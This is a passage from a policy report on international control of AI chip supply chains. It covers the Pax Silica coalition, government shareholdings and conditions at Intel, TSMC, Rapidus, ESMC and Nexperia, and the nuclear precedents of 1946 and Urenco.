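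Taiwan at least gets something for its cooperation, which the Netherlands would not under MATCH. But Taiwan must adopt an American rule, and it is in an unusually weak position to refuse because it relies on the United States for its defence against China. The Netherlands has the EU's support and can hold out for longer. A plurilateral group built from separate bargains like these would probably reflect how much each member needed the United States more than how much of the supply chain it controlled.

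## Pax Silica: a supply-chain coalition led by the United States

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of partners in the chip trade that aims to secure the supplies on which AI depends, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. By August 2026 the coalition had 25 signatories, including most of the places that control a chokepoint in chip production, but they have promised one another very little.

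### Who signed which text

Governments can sign three separate texts. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* sets out general aims. The June 2026 Declaration on AI Opportunity supports pro-growth AI policies and investment in infrastructure, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). The November 2026 San Francisco Declaration is about protecting technology and infrastructure.

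| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Founding declaration | 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| Founding declaration | January to May 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates, India, Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway |
| Founding declaration | June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |
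| Founding declaration | July 2026 | Italy |
| AI Opportunity | June 2026 | 35 countries |
| San Francisco | 15 November 2026 | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |

Published counts of Pax Silica's members vary. The Washington think tank ITIF's timeline, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), lists seven founders and 25 signatories by August, which matches the table. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven founders, perhaps because it includes governments that attended the launch without signing. An editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, counts 26 signatories in November. The extra signatory may be Lithuania, whose foreign minister said in September that it planned to join, according to Daily Baltic's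 *Budrys* (2026).

The ten San Francisco signatories are the first ten governments that joined Pax Silica, and none is an EU member. Mint, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. As of early December, there was no report that they had.

The Netherlands has been cautious from the start. It attended the launch but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, and it joined only in June, during its dispute with Washington over ASML. The European Commission signed for the whole EU that same week, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". European leaders do not seem to think that membership has solved the problem of dependence. On 3 December, ASML, Airbus, Siemens and five other companies announced a coalition,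 initiated by the French president and the Dutch prime minister, to make Europe less dependent on both the United States and China. At its launch, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, complained that both countries had restricted access to advanced technology, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

Taiwan has signed neither the founding declaration nor the San Francisco one, presumably for diplomatic reasons, since most of the signatories do not recognise it as a state. The State Department left Taiwan off the list of participants it published before the launch, and Helberg then denied sidelining it. Focus Taiwan reported him as saying that Taiwan "was at the table" and took part in the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors. Taiwan is now a "non-signatory participant" and sent a deputy minister to the June summit. The San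 Francisco declaration on protecting AI technology lacks the signatures of both Taiwan, which hosts most of TSMC's leading fabs, and the Netherlands, which hosts ASML.

### What the signatories promise

The founding declaration is a list of intentions. Its signatories "encourage" partnerships, "seek" trusted networks and "intend" to strengthen cooperation. They come closest to a commitment when they say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but they do not define a trusted partner. On the protection of sensitive technology, they "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". The word "respective" leaves each government with its own export rules. A Dutch minister who licensed a sale to China over American objections would not break any promise in the text.

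The San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints with a State Department note, is more precise about what needs protecting. Its signatories define sensitive technologies as the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, and the means of producing them. A technology qualifies if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. It also qualifies if its unauthorised transfer would threaten the signatories' security. Lithography machines, HBM and chip designs could fit this definition. A second definition covers infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks.

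The signatories do not specify who is hostile. If ASML sells SMIC an immersion machine with a Dutch licence, the sale is authorised and is not theft, but American officials might well call it acquisition by a hostile actor. Washington and The Hague could both sign this text without settling their disagreement over such sales.

Mint reports that the signatories have agreed to compile a joint list of critical technologies, including chip design and chipmaking equipment. The published declaration neither contains such a list nor calls for one, so the working groups will presumably write it. A joint list could become important, as CoCom's lists did. But neither declaration provides for a veto like CoCom's, or obliges members to block a sale or even require a licence for it.

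The State Department has proposed five working groups, which would cover innovation-friendly policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. Neither declaration creates a secretariat or gives members a vote, and there are no inspections or penalties. The State Department coordinates the work. The text also uses the Trump administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence", with a footnote stating that some participants take it to mean artificial intelligence.

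### The fund and the Panama project

Helberg announced in March 2026 that the United States would put $250 million into an investment consortium for Pax Silica. The US government would administer that money itself and choose projects jointly with investors such as Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. *US Plans $250 Million Stake in Global Supply Chain Fund*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics, reports that he was seeking up to $1 trillion in commitments. The updated version, Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026), instead gives $1 trillion as the total that the participating investors manage. The updated account is far more plausible, and it means that nobody has pledged anything close to $1 trillion.

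The American share is also uncertain. The State Department said only that it "intends, working with Congress," to allocate the $250 million, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found no records showing how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Even the full sum would be less than 1 per cent of ASML's 2025 sales, too little to buy much influence over chipmaking, and Helberg's priorities are in any case minerals, logistics and energy. Under his plan, countries would need to contribute capital to have a say in the investments. Singapore and Abu Dhabi would do so through their state investors, but Chile or Greece apparently would have no say through membership alone.

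The United States has offered up to $50 million for a second project, PaxPass, a platform that would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk and speed trusted ones through customs, beginning in Panama. By comparing cargo manifests with customs declarations and shipping records, it could expose a consignment of chips whose papers do not match. Nothing else in Pax Silica resembles verification. Panama is an odd place to start looking for smuggled AI chips, though, because they are valuable enough to travel by air.

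The State Department invited bids for the platform on 12 August and closed applications eight days later. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not identify a recipient. Customs officers would still make decisions under national law. It is not yet clear who could see the data, or how a company could correct a mistake that had made it lose trusted status.

### Little control, and few democratic credentials

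Pax Silica does not give its members any of the usual forms of control over chip manufacturing. They do not jointly own a fab, cannot send inspectors into one, and have set no common conditions on sales. *European Union*, from the Digital Policy Alert database of government measures, lists the declaration under "export licensing requirement", but the text contains no such requirement.

In one respect, the coalition suggests a move towards looser control. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as a reversal because it offers trusted partners the full range of technology and has so far attached no licensing terms.

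Pax Silica also includes undemocratic states. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies whose rulers do not face national elections, and Kazakhstan's government is authoritarian. The two Gulf states signed the San Francisco Declaration, while Taiwan and the Netherlands, both democracies, have not. Helberg sees this mix as an achievement. He said in February that Israel and Qatar had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies", according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). That is a respectable basis for a trade partnership, but it means supporters cannot defend the group as a way of keeping AI chips in democratic hands.

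Parliaments have had little role in Pax Silica. Ministers and officials signed its declarations, which create no legal duties, so governments generally did not need to seek a vote. The US Senate Appropriations Committee has called for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica, but only in explanatory material that does not have the force of law.

Scrutiny has been much livelier in the Philippines, where the US and Philippine governments plan a 4,000-acre industrial hub in Tarlac province as part of the coalition. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency responsible for the site, said that the Americans had asked for the hub to operate under US law and for their staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg replied that his remarks had been taken out of context and that he had wanted only legal certainty for investors. After street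 protests in November, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. promised that the site would have no data centres and said that his government had not signed any agreement on it, according to SunStar's *Marcos*. The Philippine ambassador in Washington has said that the plan will go before the Philippine Congress, and the Akbayan party, in a statement carried as SunStar's *#wegotmail*, promised to examine every provision.

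Marcos also argued that joining gives the Philippines a chance to help shape AI instead of accepting decisions made elsewhere. This is the best answer to the complaint that countries that control no chokepoints have no say. So far, however, members could have influence only through the working groups, and the Philippines has not signed the declaration that sets them up.

### Pooled strengths, or separate bargains

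Helberg's main argument for the coalition is that a chip's designer, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries, so no government can protect the supply chain alone. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, claims that the partners' combined capabilities exceed those of any centrally planned economy. Both are right about the division of labour, but the coalition benefits from its combined strengths only if members use them together, which the declarations do not require.

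The case is stronger for raw materials. China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Standard. Beijing already restricts exports of some of these minerals and could go further. Australia and Kazakhstan have mines, the Gulf states have money, and Japan and South Korea have buyers, so together they could support refineries that none of them would build alone. The Standard doubts that this can happen quickly, and is probably right. Still, a loose group suits this task better than it suits export controls. If one member fails to build a refinery, the others still have theirs, but one member that keeps selling a machine can defeat everyone else's ban.

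Pax Silica's lack of obligations has probably helped it grow, since governments can join without giving up their dealings with China. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to talks with Beijing on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of practical cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing. The Standard argues that this flexibility shows the limits of Washington's bloc.

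Much of the coalition's practical work consists of deals between the United States and one other member. Kazakhstan is to get a zone for securing minerals, Panama the cargo project and the Philippines its hub. At the June summit, officials met investors and company executives, and many of the delegations sought investment. A government that joined to get a factory has little reason to accept a costly export ban later. Helberg denies that the United States promotes only its own interests, and points to the technology industries that Israel and the Emirates have built with American products. The Carnegie Endowment advises the State Department to avoid coercion, because countries such as India also want technology of their own.

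The Dutch experience is less encouraging than Helberg's examples. After the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, Congress continued preparing the MATCH Act, which would restrict ASML with or without Dutch agreement. Membership gave the Dutch no forum to contest the bill.

### China's objection and its own organisation

China rejects this approach. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration in November, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological divisions and closed, exclusive groupings, VOA (2026) reported. The point about ideology is weak, given that Pax Silica includes Gulf monarchies and Kazakhstan. The complaint about exclusivity is fairer, because American officials choose whom to invite and say openly that they want less dependence on Chinese suppliers. However, neither declaration names China, and the State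 Department says it does not want to isolate any country.

China offers an alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in a speech in Shanghai in July 2025, where he also named the shortage of AI chips as an obstacle to progress. China launched WAICO there on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members. By November it had 37 members, mostly from the Global South. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, as well as Kazakhstan, which also belongs to Pax Silica.

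WAICO, whose slogan is "AI for All", calls for inclusive governance to prevent Western technology companies from monopolising AI. Its aims, as The Standard describes them, do not include a role in making chips or controlling their sale. Apart from China, none of the members The Standard names has a company at one of the main chokepoints, and advanced AI chips are scarce in China. WAICO may give countries that only buy chips a place to press for better access, but it has few chips to offer them.

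## Governments as shareholders in chip factories

Several governments have bought shares in chipmakers or subsidised them, although Pax Silica gives its members no share in one another's chip factories. In 2025 the Dutch government took emergency powers over a chipmaker without paying anything. Public money can make a company answerable to the public if it comes with a seat on the board, access to records or a veto over a sale. Small shareholdings have given governments few of these rights, while written conditions have given them more, at least while officials kept the conditions in force.

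Intel and Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, want to compete with TSMC in making the most advanced chips. Nexperia and ESMC, the joint venture in Dresden, specialise in simpler chips, many of them for cars.

| Company | Public stake or money | Who appoints directors | Who can examine records | Who can block a takeover | Who can question the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 8.6% of shares, in return for $8.9 billion in grants | Shareholders; no government seat | Government has no information rights as a shareholder | US government, under investment law and remaining grant terms | Congress, federal courts |
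| TSMC | 6.4% of shares | Shareholders; one of ten directors represents the state fund | Court-appointed inspector, if holders of 1% ask | Taiwan's investment regulators | Taiwan's parliament |
| Rapidus | About ¥2.9 trillion planned by fiscal 2027, including share purchases | Shareholders | Japan's Board of Audit | Government, through a planned "golden share" | Japan's parliament |
| ESMC | €5 billion subsidy, no state shares | Four corporate owners | German federal auditors, for the grant | German government, under investment law | German parliament, EU courts |
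| Nexperia | None | Normally its owner; a court has added a director | Court-ordered investigators | Court-appointed officials | Dutch parliament and courts |

### Intel's grants become shares

The United States began by attaching conditions to subsidies. The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered about $52 billion in incentives for chipmaking, and the largest share went to Intel, which makes its own processors and wants to make chips for other companies. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors, summarises its contract with the Commerce Department, under which Intel could receive up to $7.8 billion for plants in four states. The department would pay only as Intel reached milestones such as completing buildings, producing wafers and winning outside customers. Intel also had to spend at least $35 billion on research in the United States over five years. If a project earned more than expected, Intel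 would share the excess with the government, up to 75 per cent of the grant. Control of Intel or its fabs could be sold only on set terms or with the department's consent, and Intel could have to repay the money after a serious breach.

Nine months later, the department exchanged most of these conditions for shares. Under an agreement of 22 August 2025, the government would release $5.7 billion in grants and pay Intel another $3.2 billion under a programme to make chips for the military (Intel, *Form 8-K*, 2025). In return it would get up to 433.3 million shares, which was then 9.9 per cent of the company. More than a third of the shares went into escrow until Intel received the military money. The holding has since fallen to about 8.6 per cent, because the number of Intel shares outstanding had risen to 5.02 billion by March 2026 (Intel, 2026).

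Intel (2025) called the government's investment passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and follow its recommendations on other matters, except those that threaten the agreement or Intel's relationship with the government. Excluding the shares in escrow, the government held about 7 per cent of the shares represented at the 2026 annual meeting. These committed votes make it harder for other shareholders to replace the directors, so public ownership has made the board less accountable to them without making it accountable to the public.

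The government also gave up much of the control it already had. Another Intel *Form 8-K* (2025) reports that a contract amendment of 27 August removed the milestones, the profit sharing and any workforce rules that went beyond existing law. Intel still cannot use the grants for dividends or share buybacks, and it still faces restrictions on expanding production in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign entities.

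Financially, the exchange looks good for taxpayers. *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion column hostile to the deal, reports that the shares were worth $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026. Profit sharing under the old contract could have returned at most about $5.9 billion. But the holding had been worth $61.7 billion at the end of June. The public now bears the risk of a volatile share price and cannot freely vote its shares to influence the company's strategy.

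Court documents show how the government got these terms. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The minutes record that directors found the economic terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later.

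Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has sued the board and the department, alleging that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The department says the CHIPS Act allows it to enter into such "transactions as may be necessary", while the plaintiffs say the minutes show no sign that directors took legal advice on the government's authority. A federal judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. Intel warned investors in August 2025 that a court or Congress might later find the deal unauthorised.

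Congress has poor information for making that judgment. Four federal agencies hold stakes in companies, but none keeps a full list, according to Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*, which summarises an investigation by Fortune. No federal budget document included the value of the Intel stake. By contrast, when the government bought into banks in 2008, Congress created a special inspector general and its own oversight. Fortune also found that accounts in President Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets in a trust. Still, a president who can affect Intel's share price through policy should not have a personal interest in it.

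### The limit on foreign owners

In March 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC had invited Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom to invest in a joint venture that would run Intel's fabs. Under the proposal, TSMC would operate the fabs but own no more than half of the venture. The Trump administration had asked TSMC to help Intel, but it did not want Intel or its manufacturing division to become fully foreign-owned. The Information reported in April that TSMC might take only 20 per cent. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, then denied that the company was in such talks, and the year ended without a deal.

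Under the reported plan, TSMC would have supplied the manufacturing knowledge, which Intel needed most, while American companies would have kept at least half of the ownership. No foreign government would have had a share or a vote. States have shared more control than this in uranium enrichment, where several have owned a company together.

The administration resisted losing an American company, but it already accepted foreign ownership of fabs on American soil. TSMC wholly owns its fabs in Arizona, which also received CHIPS Act money. Intel is more politically important than a new Taiwanese plant because it is the only American company that makes advanced processors in its own fabs.

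The August agreement discourages a similar venture by other means. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 per cent, the government may buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, whether the new owners are American or foreign. At the price on 1 December, it would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth about $15 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. Under the 2024 contract, the department could have reviewed a particular sale and given or refused consent. For most buyers, the new terms replace that decision with a financial penalty that applies whether or not the sale serves the public.

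### What a tenth of TSMC would buy

Taiwan's government helped found TSMC in 1987 and at first held almost half of the company. The government's National Development Fund still held 6.4 per cent, according to TSMC's annual report for 2024, and one of the company's ten directors represents the fund. Taiwan's parliament can question ministers about the fund and examines its budget, but it does not direct TSMC. The state has more power over the company as a regulator than as a shareholder. For example, TSMC needs official approval for large investments abroad, and would need it even if the fund sold all its shares.

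Buying more influence would be very expensive. At the end-of-2025 closing price of NT$1,550 a share, a tenth of TSMC, or about 2.59 billion shares, would cost about NT$4 trillion (roughly $128 billion). That is more than the roughly NT$3 trillion that Taiwan's cabinet proposed for the entire 2026 central government budget, and about two and a half times the incentives in the American CHIPS Act. A purchase on this scale would also drive up the share price.

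A government that owned 10 per cent of TSMC could guarantee itself one director. Taiwanese companies use cumulative voting, in which each share carries as many votes as there are seats, and a shareholder may give all of them to one candidate. On a ten-seat board, anyone who controls more than one eleventh of the votes cast, about 9.1 per cent, can guarantee a seat, because the remaining votes are too few to put ten other candidates ahead. Guaranteeing a majority of six seats requires more than six elevenths, or about 55 per cent. A government with 10 per cent could not decide which customers TSMC serves or stop it from building a fab.

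A government that owned a tenth of TSMC would have some access to information. Under Taiwanese company law, shareholders who have held 1 per cent of a company for six months can ask a court to appoint an inspector to examine its accounts and particular transactions. But a 1 per cent stake would give a government the same right for a tenth of the price, and Taiwan's fund already has that right. A foreign government would also need Taipei's permission to buy a tenth of TSMC. If a state wants to know how many AI chips TSMC makes and for whom, requiring the company by law to report this would be cheaper and more reliable.

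### Rapidus and Dresden

Japan has taken on far more of the risk at Rapidus than the United States has at Intel. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion, and it aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027. By November 2025, the industry ministry planned to bring public support to about ¥2.9 trillion by fiscal 2027, roughly 400 times the founders' initial investment. Private investors have since added more, but Rapidus could not have attempted the project without state support.

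The Japanese ministry's plan included a golden share, a single share that would let it veto major decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer, without holding a majority of the votes. Japan's Board of Audit can examine the accounts of companies that receive subsidies. Parliament also changed the law in 2025 to let a public agency invest in chipmakers, so legislators voted on state ownership before the state bought shares. In the United States, officials bought shares before such a vote and are now defending their authority in court.

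Germany chose to subsidise a fab without owning any of it. TSMC runs ESMC, the joint venture building the plant in Dresden, and owns 70 per cent of it. The European chipmakers Infineon and NXP and the engineering company Bosch own 10 per cent each. Germany promised €5 billion, about half the cost of the plant. Because EU law restricts national subsidies, the European Commission had to approve the payment, which it did in August 2024.

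The Commission's approval came with commitments from ESMC. In a declared supply crisis, the plant must fill priority orders for Europe first. It must also give smaller European companies and universities access to its production and share any unexpectedly high profits with Germany. These commitments cost the public far less than a 10% stake in TSMC would, and the duty to fill priority orders gives European authorities a say in which customers are served first, which no single TSMC director has. However, the commitments apply only to this plant, not to TSMC's leading fabs in Taiwan.

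### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States placed on its trade blacklist in December 2024. At the end of September 2025, Washington extended the blacklist's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed firms (Baker McKenzie, *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia*, 2025). The Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened at about the same time because he feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, was moving technology and money out of Nexperia.

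Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. It let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia* reported that for a year Nexperia would need approval to move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions. The state bought no shares and appointed no directors.

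The order took effect on 30 September, and parliament was still awaiting a briefing two weeks later, according to DutchNews.nl's *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025). Nexperia could ask a court to review the order, but this would not suspend it. Karremans doubted that the company would obey. NL Times' *New evidence* describes a letter in which he warned that Nexperia could still lose crucial processes and knowledge to places outside Europe.

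On 1 October, a court took much stronger measures. At the request of some of Nexperia's board members, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang and appointed a director with a decisive vote. It also placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The last share stayed with Wingtech's holding company so that it could attend shareholder meetings and see shareholder information, according to the court's explanation, Rechtspraak's *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber*. Wingtech therefore lost control but kept a right to information that the American government gave up at Intel. The court did not rule on whether the minister had been right to intervene.

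China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant in early October. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reported that Honda had to halt production of some cars and that other manufacturers searched for substitutes. Beijing relaxed the ban after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month. On 19 November the minister suspended his order, which the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents as a response to Chinese goodwill. Some reporting duties continued, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

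The minister's powers over Nexperia lasted seven weeks, but the court's measures are still in place. According to the law firm CMS, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation in February 2026, which also covers Nexperia's dealings with the Dutch government. The court has to hear both sides and give reasons, so Wingtech has more protection than it would under a ministerial order. It is also harder for Beijing to bargain over a court judgment, because ministers cannot offer to withdraw it.

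Neither the minister nor the court has been able to control Nexperia's Chinese business. Wingtech now controls the subsidiaries there, according to the court-appointed officials, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace lost supply. In May 2026, Wingtech sued in the Chinese city of Dongguan, demanding CNY8 billion and the return of control (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). The Dongguan court froze CNY2.1 billion of assets in August. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

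On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. The officials may now look for investors. Wingtech says the officials want it to keep the Chinese companies while outsiders take control of the rest, which it calls expropriation. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported that the officials deny preparing to sell a majority or split the company. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no force in China.

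The dispute has been ruinous for Wingtech, whose revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. It also shows that taking over a chipmaker gives limited control when the company depends on plants in several countries. A Dutch court can decide who votes Nexperia's shares, but it cannot control the company's factory in Dongguan without Chinese cooperation. An international body that owned shares in TSMC or Samsung would have the same problem if the fabs' host government disagreed with it.

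### Can conditions give the public a say?

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, argued in a March 2024 essay that American policy assumes more AI development is good for the public without explaining what the public will gain. The CHIPS Act and a proposed national computing resource for researchers would put public money into concentrated markets without changing who dominates them. The computing plan set aside $2.25 billion for contracts with commercial cloud providers, which would give researchers more compute but also give the largest suppliers another customer.

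In 2025 the AI Now Institute added that talk of a race with China helps AI companies win subsidies and portray regulation as a threat to the nation. It fears that governments will come to see the leading companies as too strategically important to fail. A government that owns shares in a company has a further reason to protect it, because strict rules could reduce the value of the investment. The Los Angeles Times column argues that government stakes in some companies put their competitors at a disadvantage.

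The criticism that governments are strengthening dominant firms applies more to the cloud contracts than to Intel or Rapidus. Intel has fallen far behind Nvidia in AI chips and TSMC in manufacturing, and Rapidus has yet to establish itself, so helping them could make the industry less concentrated. The complaint that the public has no say is harder to answer. Intel's directors, the Commerce Department and the White House settled the terms of the US government's stake within days, and neither Congress nor the communities around Intel's plants took part.

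Defenders of subsidies can reply that governments may attach enforceable conditions. The 2024 Intel contract, for example, included measurable targets, a share of profits for the public and a threat of repayment. But the Commerce Department both wrote and enforced these conditions, so it could drop most of them by amending the contract, without asking Congress. The restrictions on foreign expansion and joint research survived because the CHIPS Act itself required them. Legislators who want conditions to outlast a change of government should therefore write them into the law that provides the money.

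Another safeguard on the Dresden subsidy is that the Commission approved it on the basis of ESMC's commitments, which Germany cannot waive on its own. If ESMC misused the aid, the Commission could order it to repay the money. Competitors can also challenge the approval in the EU's courts. These rules provide modest multinational oversight without requiring the EU to own shares in the company.

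## Nuclear precedents and the proposed Secure Chips Agreement

Buying shares in a chipmaker has given governments little say over what it makes or who gets its products. After 1945 states faced a similar problem with nuclear fuel. A US proposal for an international body to own the dangerous plants failed. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany later set up a joint company, and most other countries kept their plants but let inspectors in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2025) proposes a treaty on AI chips, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the inspection system.

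The same nuclear plants can serve civilian and military purposes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise the share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors, but they can also raise it to the roughly 90 per cent that bomb designers want. Reactors also produce plutonium, which can be separated from the spent fuel and used in weapons.

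### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants for a plan to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, recommended an international Atomic Development Authority.

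The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries and all plants that could produce bomb material. Countries and companies could still do less dangerous work, such as operating small research reactors, under licence and using fuel leased from the Authority. Because the Authority would still own the fuel, its staff would have a reason to visit.

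The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police nationally owned plants. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to establish what the uranium is for, whereas if only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation. Under such a rule, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The consultants also thought that a body that only inspected would fail to attract good scientists and would fall behind the technology. In the letter forwarding the report, Acheson (1946) and his committee agreed that an agency with merely police-like powers offered little hope.

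As an owner, the Authority could also choose plant designs that simplified auditing and avoid ore deposits that were hard to monitor. It could spread plants among countries so that none would gain a military advantage by seizing those on its soil. The consultants thought the concentration of uranium in a few places caused dangerous rivalry between states, and wanted to end this by taking the ore out of national control.

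For chips, the equivalent would be an international body that owned the leading fabs and ASML's EUV business, with a ban on all others. The ban would be fairly easy to enforce, since Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can hide a fab for frontier AI chips today. Taking over the industry would be much harder. In 1946 there were no commercial nuclear power stations, and the US government already owned the main American plants. Leading fabs belong to private shareholders and also make the processors in phones and laptops. The new body would therefore have to run a large part of the consumer electronics industry and compensate the owners of some of the world's most valuable companies.

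The consultants' line between safe and dangerous activities was also less reliable than they hoped. They relied partly on "denatured" uranium and plutonium, mixtures that would supposedly be useless for bombs without difficult further processing. This was too optimistic about plutonium. They foresaw that the line might move, and wanted the Authority to do its own weapons research so that it would learn of any change first. A chip authority would need similar expertise, because better algorithms keep changing how much compute is dangerous.

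Under the plan, the United States would give up its monopoly gradually. The Authority would take over raw materials first, then industrial production, and finally research on explosives. The United States would also share information in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures, needed just to negotiate, could shorten another industrial country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The plan let the United States keep making bombs at the outset and left the date for stopping to be decided later.

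President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch changed it before presenting it. His speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, kept the idea of an international authority for the dangerous activities. His main addition was automatic punishment for violations, which went much further than the consultants had, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Baruch also insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this clause "unrealistic".

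The order of events was just as contentious, because each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, reported that under the American terms, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once a control system was working. According to the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which belonged to the United States.

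The commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949. Soviet leaders had reason to expect that American allies would outvote them in any new authority.

Softer terms might not have changed the result. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that the Soviets had put atomic energy last on a long agenda when the foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the UN talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the consultants' original version,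 which relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, also depended on Soviet goodwill. An American plan for chips could run into the same difficulty over timing if it asked China to stop building its own fabs while the United States kept most of the world's compute.

### Urenco: three governments and one company

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had been working on gas centrifuges separately before they signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop and use them together. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and thousands of machines in sequence gradually enrich the uranium. By cooperating, the three countries could share the cost and depend less on American fuel, and West Germany could enter the business without worrying its neighbours as much as a purely German plant would have.

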